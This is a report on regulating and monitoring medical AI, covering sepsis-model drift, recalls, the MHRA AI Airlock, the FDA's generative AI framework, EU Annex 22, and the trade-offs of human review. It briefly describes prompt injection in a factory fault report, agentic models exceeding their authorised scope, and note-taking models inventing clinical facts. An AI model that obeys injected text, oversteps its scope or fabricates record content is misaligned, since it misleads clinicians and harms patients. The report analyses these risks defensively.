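The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It would have sent the hospital nearly 7,000 alerts, but only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in good time.

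Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes and on when doctors began treatment, whereas Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria and counted only scores from before the patient met those criteria. Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. A higher alert threshold could have reduced the number of false alarms, but the model would then have missed more cases. Changing the threshold could not have raised the AUC, because the AUC is calculated across all thresholds. Raising it would have required a different model or retraining on local data.

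A later Michigan study, published by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in 2024, found that the model performed worse when only its earlier scores were counted. Over patients' whole stays, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 percent of the time. This fell to 62 percent when the study counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent when it counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the usual sign that somebody suspects infection. The model seems to have learned partly from doctors' suspicions, which makes it a poor check on doctors who do not yet suspect infection.

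Drift also affected the model. When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent across 24 hospitals. Total alerts rose by 43 percent even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Many people with COVID-19 had the fever and fast breathing that the model associated with sepsis. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off that April.

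In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. Those changes address the main criticisms, but local training gives each hospital a slightly different model, so each hospital's version needs its own test.

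### What recalls reveal

Recalls publicly record some of the failures that occur after the FDA authorises a device. In August 2025 Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices they studied, about 6 percent, had been involved in 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement (109 recalls), followed by a delay or loss of function (44). About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general.

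Most of the recalls involved devices with no publicly reported clinical validation. Better tests would plausibly have found some of the faults before sale, especially the measurement errors, but the study doesn't prove that missing validation caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls. These companies may cut corners to release products quickly, as the researchers suspect, or they may sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault.

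Early recalls make up a larger share of recalls now than they eventually will, because the FDA authorised many of these devices too recently for a late recall to have happened. A recall also doesn't always mean that hospitals send a product back, since the maker of faulty software can often address the fault with an update or a warning.

Recalls are also a poor guide to drift, because a recall requires somebody to notice a fault and trace it to the device. Staff soon notice software that crashes, but if a model's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent when a clinic changes its scanner, each missed cancer looks like an ordinary human mistake.

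### Measuring performance before the outcome is known

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare the model's outputs with the correct answers, but these may not be known until much later. A breast-screening clinic may wait up to two years to learn of its interval cancers, and until then it has to rely on indirect signals.

| Signal | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
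| Inputs, such as image contrast, patients' ages and missing data | Same day | Any property that nobody thought to measure |
| Outputs, such as the share of examinations with a top score | Same day | A loss of sensitivity when most top scores are false alarms |
| Users' behaviour, such as reading time and how often they overrule the model | Same day | Whether faster reading reflects skill or carelessness |
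| Biopsy results of women recalled for tests | Weeks | Cancers in women whom nobody recalled |
| Interval cancers | Up to two years or more | Little, but the information comes late |

The clinic can also rerun the software on old mammograms with known diagnoses. This would expose a faulty update but not a problem with a new machine, because the old images did not come from that machine. To test the machine, the clinic has to collect new images from it and have experts read them without seeing the score.

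Once it has chosen a signal, the clinic has to decide how large a change should trigger an investigation. Suppose it performs 2,000 examinations a month and the software normally gives 7 percent of them, or 140, the top score. By chance alone, the number would vary with a standard deviation of:

√(2,000 × 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 11.4

A common choice is to investigate any month that is more than three standard deviations from normal, here below 106 or above 174. If nothing has changed, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 30 years. Limits of two standard deviations would detect problems sooner but give a false alarm about once in 22 months. A hospital that tracked 20 signals with these tighter limits would average nearly one false alarm a month, and its staff might stop investigating.

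Wide limits, however, can miss small changes. If a new machine reduced the share of top scores from 7 to 6 percent, the monthly count would fall below 106 only about once a year. Statisticians therefore also use charts that add up small deviations over time, so that several slightly low months in a row trigger an investigation even if no single month would.

### Statistical and clinical significance

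These limits separate real changes from chance, but they don't show whether a real change matters to patients. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has some practical experience with that question from its AI Airlock, a "sandbox" in which it works with makers to see how its rules apply to real products. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that performance thresholds should be both statistically detectable and clinically meaningful.

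A threshold can easily have one of these properties without the other. In a national programme with a million examinations a year, a rise in top scores from 7.0 to 7.1 percent would be almost four standard deviations from normal. Such a rise would be very unlikely to be due to chance, but it would add only one second reading per 1,000 women.

A small clinic has the opposite problem. Suppose it sees 40 women with breast cancer a year, and the software's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent, so that it misses cancer in four more women a year. With a limit of three standard deviations, the clinic would investigate only if the software found 30 or fewer of the 40 cancers. Even at 80 percent sensitivity, the chance of that in any year is only about one in four.

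A better procedure is for the clinic to decide what loss of sensitivity would lead it to act, then calculate how many cases it needs to detect that loss. If it sees too few cases, it can pool its data with other clinics that use the same version and similar machines. However, averaging the pooled data can hide a serious fault at one clinic.

Products in the Airlock faced this problem in several forms. Eye2Gene helps identify the genes behind inherited eye diseases, but these diseases affect few patients, and a genetic test often fails to settle the diagnosis. DeepX AI assesses skin lesions, and a good overall result could hide poor performance on skin tones that are scarce in British data. Octopath looks for cancer in tissue samples, and its sensitivity was about 91 percent but varied noticeably from week to week.

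The MHRA attributes Octopath's variation to changes in the patient population. Small samples could produce similar variation. In a laboratory with 50 positive samples a week, chance alone would put most weekly results between about 83 and 99 percent. A maker should check that a bad week's result is outside this range before retraining a model in response.

### When the supervisor changes

People may check a system's outputs less closely as they get used to it being right, so the MHRA advises against treating the supervisor as a fixed safeguard, as safety cases usually do. Participants in the Airlock's workshops raised this concern about a product that drafts clinical notes with a precision of 98.9 percent. Their concern was expert judgement, and the programme did not measure how many errors users caught over time, but it is consistent with research on rare targets.

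A decline in scrutiny can cancel the benefit of an update. Suppose software misses 2 percent of cancers and the radiologist catches 80 percent of those misses, so 0.4 percent of cancers escape both. An update then halves the software's miss rate to 1 percent. If the radiologist has come to trust the software and now catches only half of its misses, 0.5 percent of cancers escape both. Patients would be slightly worse off, even though the update would have passed every test in a change control plan that covered only the model.

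The workshops suggested reading time and the extent of users' edits as indirect signs of how carefully people review outputs. Both are easy to record, but neither measures errors caught. A radiologist's reading time may fall from 30 to 20 seconds because she has learned where to look or because she is checking less carefully. Her employer can find out which by mixing into her work past examinations with known cancers that the software missed, as airports do when they add pictures of weapons to baggage scans. The results would also show whether she needs to slow down or the software needs a different display.

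The MHRA recommends that makers monitor whether oversight is still meaningful in practice. They will need help from hospitals, since they usually can't see how long a radiologist spends on an image or how many she has to read that day.

Sometimes an organisation reduces oversight on purpose. DeepX explored whether a change control plan could let doctors gradually stop confirming each of the system's outputs. Even if the model stayed the same, its mistakes would then reach patients unchecked. The MHRA points out that such a change could alter the device's risk profile, its legal classification and the assumptions behind its approval. It concludes that the technical size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Removing a "confirm" button may affect patients much more than retraining the model.

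The UK had no formal rules for change control plans during the Airlock's second phase. Draft regulations published while the MHRA was writing its report would introduce such rules for devices assessed by an independent approved body, but not for the lowest-risk class of devices or general laboratory tests. One participant, Panakeia, already had an improved version of its tool for analysing bowel cancer samples, with the same purpose and risk class as the old one. It was unclear from the guidance whether this counted as a significant change. This uncertainty can lead makers to delay good updates or to release risky ones without review.

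### Staged authorisation

In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent group that the MHRA had set up a year earlier, proposed a more gradual form of approval. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares it to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits. The MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe and effective in real use, and monitoring would continue while the model remained in service.

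This approach could let patients benefit earlier from a promising model while exposing few of them to its faults. The regulator would also see how the model performs with ordinary staff and equipment, which tests before approval often fail to show. The Epic model might have spread more slowly if the first few hospitals to use it had been required to publish such results.

The learner stage would still have to last long enough to show how many cancers the software misses. Suppose the MHRA wanted good evidence that screening software misses no more than one cancer in 100. By the usual calculation, the software would have to be tested on at least 300 cancers and miss none. At six cancers per 1,000 women, this means screening 50,000 women. Five large clinics might do that in a year, but they would then have to wait up to two more years for the interval cancers. If the MHRA granted full authorisation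 earlier, it would have to rely on the indirect signals.

Results from the learner stage may also overstate how much protection human supervision provides. Radiologists who know that a model is on probation will probably watch it closely, but their attention may fade after full authorisation. The MHRA could reduce this problem by making later authorisation conditional on repeated tests of the radiologists as well as the software.

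The MHRA has accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the response, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). It has not yet changed any law, and it has committed only to exploring possible routes to staged authorisation. It plans to publish draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026, including proposals for devices that adapt during use, and a detailed timetable by spring 2027.

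The most serious objection to monitoring is that health services may lack the resources to do it. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that carried out research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. If a hospital uses 20 AI products and spends one day a month checking each, the checks alone require more than one full-time employee. Investigating alarms and reading extra scans to establish the correct answers would take more staff time. A large teaching hospital may have a data team that can do this, but a small hospital may not, and having fewer cases also makes drift harder to detect.

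Makers could bear more of the cost, since they can compare results from many hospitals, but they have a commercial interest in finding that their products work. A shared national service would be more independent and would avoid repeating the same analysis in every hospital, but it would still need local staff to report when a scanner had changed or radiologists were under pressure. The government plans to help hospitals assess whether they are ready for AI and to train their workers. This is useful, but a hospital with no one to investigate an alarm should not count monitoring as a safeguard.

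## Can a general-purpose language model be a regulated component?

Developers train a general-purpose language model on a vast body of text, and people can then ask it to do almost any task they can describe. The approval methods described so far suit components that do one thing, such as accepting or rejecting tablets. A language model can come close to being such a component if its job is narrow and its output is easy to check. Approval is much harder to justify when the output is free text, such as a summary of a hospital stay, because safety then depends on a reader who may have no quick way to find the errors.

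### Five assumptions and what engineering can restore

Component approval assumes a bounded input, a repeatable output, a known training set, a fixed version and a single task. A language model fits all five assumptions poorly, and how much engineers can fix depends on what the model is used for. Suppose staff at a drug factory write a report whenever something goes wrong on a production line, and managers want a language model to label each report "may affect patients" or "does not".

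The factory can limit the input by accepting only reports typed into a fixed form, in one language and below a set length, but it can't list everything a worker might write. A report may describe a fault nobody has seen before, or contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction, such as "class this as minor" (known as prompt injection).

Ordinary software can reject any output except the two labels. The factory can also make the model always choose the most likely word instead of choosing partly at random, though its answers may still vary on a supplier's shared computers. If the model correctly labels 3,000 independent reports of dangerous faults, the factory can claim a miss rate of at most about one in 1,000, even if the output is partly random. But a report that the model mislabels in one run out of ten will probably pass the test, and an investigator may be unable to reproduce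 the error later. The model may also give different labels to two reports that describe the same fault in different words.

The training set is harder to deal with. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that a factory can't inspect the supplier's training data, so it can't show that its test cases, or near-copies of them, were absent. The model might then score well because it memorized the answers. The factory can answer much of this objection by testing the model on private reports that its staff wrote after the supplier had finished training. But it still won't know what the training data lacked, so it can't predict which faults the model will handle badly.

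A factory can keep the version fixed by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract can name a version, but Drapeau warns that the supplier may still change hidden instructions or safety filters around it. Running the same few hundred reports through the model every morning would reveal large changes. Suppliers also retire old versions, so many users will eventually have to switch. In MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), which collects participants' own reports, NHS England describes trying a switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a tool that summarises hospital notes. The summaries became more complete and concise, but harder to read.

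The last assumption is that the component does a single task. Instructions and filters can make a language model less likely to do other things, but it can still do them, whereas a tablet camera cannot suggest a diagnosis. Developers reported in 2026 that some agentic models, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks, did not reliably stay within their authorised scope. A safety argument that assumes a bounded component fails for any model that exceeds its bounds.

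With these precautions, the factory has something fairly close to a narrow classifier and can measure its error rate much as it would for a camera. If a tool writes free text instead, its maker can set the headings in advance and require quotations from the source, but no simple program can check whether every sentence is true.

### The FDA's two axes of risk

On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It rates the risk of a function on two axes. One axis is what the function does. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a guide by the consultancy Innolitics, lists four levels for this axis. The invented examples below concern a patient who takes a blood thinner.

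| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Explains what the patient's blood test measures |
| Action-directing information | Tells the patient to halve tonight's dose |
| Supervised action | Changes the prescription while a clinician supervises |
| Autonomous action | Changes the prescription alone |

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Wrong advice about a vitamin tablet will usually do little harm, but wrong advice about a blood thinner can lead to a stroke or serious bleeding.

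Within a single conversation, a chatbot can go from explaining a test to telling the patient what to do. The FDA is therefore asking how to assess risk over realistic conversations, and whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a chatbot's information less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. Participants in an AI Airlock workshop about a weight-loss coaching app thought such disclaimers were unlikely to be enough if the app encouraged people to rely on its interpretation of their health.

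Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained which generative functions count as devices, how much evidence each combination of activity and consequence would need, or how the combinations correspond to the three existing device classes. The first axis also treats supervised action as less risky than autonomous action, but the difference depends on how many errors the supervisor catches, and a doctor who approves 200 prescriptions an hour adds little protection.

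### Benchmarking, then clinical confirmation

Nobody can test every question a patient might ask, so the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach modelled on how doctors qualify. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the approach as having two stages.

The first is benchmarking, a large set of tests run without patients. It would cover clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication, and whether performance carries over to new situations. The maker of a chatbot for people on blood thinners might give it thousands of written questions and count how often it recognises signs of internal bleeding.

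The second stage, clinical confirmation, would show that the device works under real or realistic clinical conditions. The maker would choose a method to suit the risk and justify the choice. It could run the device on past patients' data, run it in "shadow" mode, where the device processes real cases but nobody acts on the output, test it with actors trained to play patients, or ask clinicians to judge the outputs. Riskier devices might need a prospective study or a randomised trial.

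The comparison with doctors is useful but limited. Examiners can assume that a doctor who answers hard questions will manage most of the easy ones. A language model may answer a hard question and fail an easy one with unusual wording, and it may have seen the examination in training. The confirmation method also matters a great deal for a supervised device. Shadow mode can show how often the device is wrong but not how often clinicians would notice, because none of them use the output. A maker whose safety argument relies on clinicians' review would need a study in which they use it.

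The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This seems reasonable for errors that are soon noticed, such as a chatbot sending healthy people to hospital. It is a bad trade-off for errors that leave little trace. For example, if a summary omits an allergy and the patient later reacts to a drug, staff may never connect the two.

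For devices built on another company's model, the FDA suggests a voluntary master file. The model's developer would give the agency information in confidence, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. The FDA's reviewers could then see information that the device maker can't get. But the file would not mean that the FDA had approved the model, and the device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product.

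In 2026 the FDA gave Breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review, to Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the designation is not permission to sell them.

### Would the FDA be licensing a kind of doctor?

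The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and to use "device" only for software that meets the legal definition. Otherwise, tools that Congress exempted could indirectly come under device rules. The Chamber also warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment.

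A more basic disagreement is whether the FDA needs a new system at all. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, after an earlier FDA meeting on generative AI, AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. The discussion paper leans towards the radiologists' view. It cites two studies that found generative AI too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current device framework and proposed a system with licensing examinations, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

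That proposal may exceed the FDA's legal authority, because the agency regulates medical products while American states license doctors. If the FDA examines software for clinical competence and then lets it do a doctor's work, it may in effect be licensing medical practice. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and fear confusion between regulators. Some of the FDA's advisers had earlier asked whether it should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* concludes that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation. The FDA expressly leaves that question open on the web page for its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled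 Medical Devices*.

The objection is strong for software that prescribes medicines on its own. It is much weaker for software that drafts X-ray reports, because a licensed radiologist still makes the diagnosis and the FDA would only be testing a product, even if the test resembles an examination. The FDA could therefore probably use benchmarking for supervised tools before anyone settles the larger question.

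### The dispute over draft Annex 22

Under the EU's draft Annex 22 on AI in medicines manufacture, factories should not use generative models in critical applications, meaning those that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Factories may use these models for other work if qualified staff confirm that the output is suitable.

The annex's requirements for independent test data, change control, confidence scores and a record of the features behind each decision suggest why it includes this limit. The first two are difficult to meet for the reasons already given. A confidence score is little help because the probability that a model assigns to its next word does not measure whether the sentence is true. A factory cannot get the record of features by asking the model to explain itself because, as Drapeau points out, even a plausible explanation is more output and may not describe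 how the model reached its answer.

Industry replies that factories have always controlled things that vary. Drapeau gives the example of potency tests that use living cells and never give exactly the same result twice. A risk-based rule would set requirements according to how much harm an error could do and what safeguards exist to prevent it. The FDA took this approach in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug applications, which sets out seven steps for companies to assess whether a model is credible for a defined use.

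The factory that labels fault reports could let its model close those labelled "does not affect patients", but a wrong label might then lead to the release of a dangerous batch. It could instead let the model add reports to the investigators' list but never remove any. A wrong label would then mostly waste time, as long as the investigators didn't begin to neglect the reports the model hadn't added. The draft would probably forbid both uses, since both bear on product quality, while a risk-based rule could forbid only the first. The risk-based rule is better in principle, but compliance with the ban is easier to check, and inspectors have reason to keep the ban until factories can show that safeguards like the add-only limit work.

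EMA held a workshop on possible safeguards on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was public, and the second was reserved for the group drafting the annex. As of 11 August, EMA was still expecting a report of the experts' advice, and the ban remained in the published draft. Drapeau's own inference is that EMA would not have held the workshop unless it was willing to reconsider the ban.

He also proposes a different unit of approval, qualifying a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task. This resembles a trial that factories run before making sterile medicines. Staff perform the whole process with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug, so that any contamination will grow and become visible, which tests the equipment and the people together. Qualifying the person and the system together has the great advantage of measuring whether the combination works,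 but it could be expensive because any change to the combination requires a reassessment. If 20 reviewers each needed half a day of testing and the supplier updated the model four times a year, the factory would spend 40 working days a year on testing.

Some factories have started using AI before the rules for it are in place. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

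### How a note-taking tool begins to influence treatment

TORTUS, one of the products in the MHRA's AI Airlock, transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. The clinician must review the draft before it enters the patient's record. The company, TORTUS AI, intends the product only for documentation, so it self-certifies it as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class.

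But other clinicians will base decisions on the note. In one test, the draft stated that a patient had no known exposure to chemicals or asbestos at work, which the transcript did not support. A doctor who read this later might wrongly rule out an asbestos-related lung disease. Another draft recorded advice to seek help if symptoms worsened, although the transcript contained no such advice. The next clinician might assume that the patient knew what to watch for.

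TORTUS AI measured how often this happens. It split each note into short passages, found those without support in the transcript, and asked another language model whether each could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or some other clinical decision. In real consultations, 39 percent of notes contained at least one unsupported passage that the model flagged when the company's safeguards were off, and 20 percent did when they were on. The useful safeguard compares each passage with the source and removes or rewrites unsupported text. A second safeguard is meant to prevent misuse of the box where clinicians type extra information. It helped in simulations full of deliberate misuse but made no significant difference in real consultations, where misuse was rare.

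The 20 percent figure needs caution. A language model made the judgements, and the company was testing its own product. In the simulated consultations, most of the passages the model flagged when the safeguards were on fell into the broad "other" category, not diagnosis or prescription. But the study counted only unsupported additions, so a note that left out a drug allergy could have received a perfect score.

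Under British rules, a device's class depends on what its maker intends it to do. If TORTUS AI deliberately added suggested diagnoses, the product might move to a higher class, where an independent body would have to examine it. If the product instead invents a statement that has the same effect on a doctor, that counts as a fault for the maker to control, and the class stays the same. TORTUS AI argues that intended purpose alone may therefore not be enough to classify a device. Reclassifying products because of their faults would be awkward, since every product has faults and the makers who looked hardest for them would suffer most. A better remedy would be to require every maker of such tools to measure and report unsupported statements and omissions, because currently no outside body checks whether a Class I maker does so.

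### Why a fluent summary is hard to check

A clinician who reviews a TORTUS note has just taken part in the consultation and can check the draft against memory. A clinician who reviews a summary of a long hospital stay often can't, because other people wrote most of the notes. Suppose a patient's record contains 60 notes of 150 words each. At 250 words a minute, the record takes 36 minutes to read, and a 300-word summary takes just over one minute. A clinician who rereads the whole record loses most of the time the summary was meant to save. One who reads only the summary may notice a contradiction, but may miss a well-written false statement and can't see what was left out.

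NHS England's summarising tool is designed to make its summaries easier to check. A language model first copies relevant quotations from the notes, and ordinary software can check that they match. The model then writes the summary from the quotations, and a further step lists points for the clinician to check. The clinician sees all this beside the notes and can accept each section, send it for editing or have someone rewrite it.

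Quotations from the source help clinicians catch false statements in a summary. If the summary makes 20 statements and each takes 15 seconds to compare with its source, the clinician can check them all in five minutes. But this check won't reveal an important fact that the model left out. The clinician also needs to look for small changes in wording, such as "likely pneumonia" in the notes becoming "pneumonia" in the summary.

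A second language model could check for omissions, but its errors may be correlated with those of the first. When NHS England tested its automatic monitoring by adding an invented disease to the test notes, the monitoring did not detect the change. The team thought this was partly because neither the summarising model nor the scoring model had prior information about the disease. The scores changed only after the team removed the symptoms and other context from the notes. Completeness scores also varied widely when the team processed the same notes 500 times, so a single score is weak evidence about a single summary.

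The team also developed a better test of completeness. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer, and a language model answered each question twice, once from the notes and once from the summary. If only the notes contained an answer, the summary had probably left something out. The test can only detect omissions of facts that the clinicians thought to ask about.

Neither Airlock project measured how many errors clinicians caught. NHS England used synthetic notes and did not complete its planned test of over-reliance. It suggests tracking how much clinicians edit each summary, which would not count the errors they miss. Clinicians may not catch errors reliably. In the earlier trial, trained physicians reasoned less accurately after seeing flawed suggestions from a language model.

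A hospital could measure this directly. Drapeau recommends testing whether reviewers can detect specific faults, such as an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. Suppose the hospital plants one serious error in each of 100 summaries and its clinicians find 60. Their true detection rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent. If the tool makes a serious error in one summary in 50, and clinicians catch real errors as often as planted ones, about one summary in 125 will still contain a serious error after review. The hospital should plant both omissions and false statements and report the detection rate for each separately, because a good rate on false statements could hide a very poor one on omissions.

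## When is it safer to let AI act without case-by-case review?

Case-by-case review can make results worse if the reviewer seldom finds an error and sometimes overrules a correct output. If a hospital plants errors in its AI summaries and its clinicians catch few of them, it can try to improve the review, but it should also consider whether to keep it. Regulators already allow a few components to act alone, including a test for diabetic eye disease and a program that reports normal chest X-rays. Both have a narrow task and pass some cases to a person.

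### The argument for removing the reviewer

Suppose a model decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 percent of the wrong outputs (60 cases) and mistakenly overrules 1 percent of the right ones (98 cases). The process now makes 238 errors instead of 200.

In general, review reduces the number of errors only if:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Human review reduces the number of wrong outputs only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. If the model's error rate is 2 percent, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. At 0.1 percent, the reviewer must be more than 999 times as likely. Reviewers therefore have to be better at telling right outputs from wrong ones as the model improves, but research on rare targets suggests that people become less likely to spot errors as errors become rarer.

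The argument has three premises, and each needs its own evidence.

One condition for letting AI act without case-by-case review is that the model alone is at least as accurate as a person working with it, on the kinds of cases it will be used for. Showing this requires a trial with a group in which the model decides alone, which MASAI did not have.

Letting AI act without case-by-case review can also be safer when the reviewer cannot tell when the model is wrong. An organisation can check this by recording every override and finding out independently who was right. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang did something similar for American bail decisions in 2023. They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used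 relevant information that it lacked. An average across all reviewers can therefore hide a few whose overrides are worth keeping.

The last premise is that nominal review hides the real risk because other people relax when they rely on it. The draft Annex 22 anticipates that a factory may test a model less because an operator has the final say. If that operator catches few errors, patients lose the protection of the testing and gain almost nothing in return. Removing the operator would at least force the factory to show that the model is safe without one. The evidence needed is a list of the tests and safeguards that the organisation dropped because it counted on the reviewer.

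The arithmetic also weights all errors equally, although they rarely cause equal harm. If the 60 corrected errors are broken tablets the AI had passed and the 98 new ones are sound tablets thrown away, the review is well worth having. The case for removing the reviewer is strongest when both kinds of error cause similar harm, or when overrides mostly add the more harmful kind.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

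Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green finds that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, and that their overrides tend to make decisions worse. He also finds that the policies create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt faulty algorithms and lets them blame the official at the end of the process.

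He proposes replacing this reliance on individuals with oversight by institutions, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green's evidence comes largely from decisions about people, such as bail, where the right answer is often disputed. A factory can check whether a tablet is cracked, so it can measure a reviewer's errors much more easily. Public approval also suits a welfare system better than a camera that inspects tablets. But device and aviation regulators could adopt the requirement for evidence that oversight works and leave the rest of their systems unchanged. Most of their rules lack such a requirement.

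His critique is not by itself a case for automation. If a reviewer cannot catch a model's errors, an organisation can remove either the reviewer or the model. Only good evidence about how the model performs on its own justifies removing the reviewer.

### What else the reviewer is for

Defenders of human review reply that reviewers do more than correct errors. Reviewers can also handle cases unlike any in the test data, notice a fault that affects the whole system, listen to objections, and take responsibility. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) separates these purposes because a person may serve one and fail at another. Six of the roles it describes appear below, with invented examples from a prescription renewal service.

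| Purpose | Example | Does it require review of every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | A doctor notices that a dose is too high for a patient with failing kidneys | Only if the doctor finds such errors reliably |
| Resilience | Doctors take over when the software fails | No, but they must stay in practice |
| Justification | A doctor explains why the service refused a renewal | No, only when a patient asks |
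| Dignity | A patient can put an objection to a person | No, only when a patient objects |
| Accountability | Someone answers for a harmful renewal | No, but that person needs real control |
| Friction | A check slows the process, so a fault reaches fewer patients | No, a fixed delay does the same |

Most of these purposes need a person somewhere in the process, but not one who approves each output. A doctor who answers patients' calls and has the authority to reverse a decision may serve dignity much better than one who signs 200 renewals an hour and has no time to hear objections. Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of carelessly placing a human in it.

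The strongest reply concerns unfamiliar cases. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. A model that checks only whether a renewal is allowed would miss that chance, and a test that scored only the renewal decision would not detect the failure. The reply holds only if the doctor looks beyond the form, which takes time and access to the patient's history.

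System-wide faults are a weaker reason to review every case. A radiologist may notice that every image from one machine is too dark, but may also see too few cases to recognise a pattern. Someone who compares results across a whole hospital is more likely to spot it. On responsibility, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that many failures are outside the control of the person in the loop, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

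### A diabetic eye test that acts alone

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, without requiring a doctor to interpret the images.

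Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes it, published the pivotal trial with colleagues that year. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of retinal imaging and received four hours of training, so the trial tested the whole procedure as clinics would use it. An independent reading centre determined the correct answers from more detailed images taken by professional photographers.

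Among the 819 patients with a software result and a reference diagnosis, the software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 who had it (87.4 percent) and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5 percent). The targets were 85 and 82.5 percent. Another 33 patients had a reference diagnosis, but the software could not analyse their images.

This is much better evidence than most AI devices have, because the study was prospective and tested the software without a doctor's help. Still, the software told about one in eight patients with the disease to come back in a year. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next test offers another chance to catch it. If the errors in the two years were independent, only 1.6 percent of patients with the disease would be missed both times. The true figure is probably higher, since the software may miss the same subtle damage again.

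Accuracy also varies with the setting. Van der Heijden and colleagues tested a European version of the software in a Dutch diabetes care programme in 2018. Only 898 of 1,415 people had images that were good enough for both the specialists and the software. The software found 91 percent of the 22 cases of referable disease under one grading scheme, but 68 percent of the 73 cases under another.

The main benefit may be that more people get tested. In 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, who were younger than the minimum age in the software's FDA authorisation. Everyone offered the AI eye test at their diabetes clinic completed it. The control group were referred to an eye specialist, and only 22 percent of them had an examination within six months. Of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result, 64 percent then saw a specialist.

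As a rough illustration, if 100 patients with retinopathy took the AI test, it would detect about 87 of the cases, and about 56 patients would reach a specialist, compared with 22 through referral alone. A reviewer who checked each result before patients received it might catch some of the 13 missed cases, but the delay could keep even more patients from reaching a specialist.

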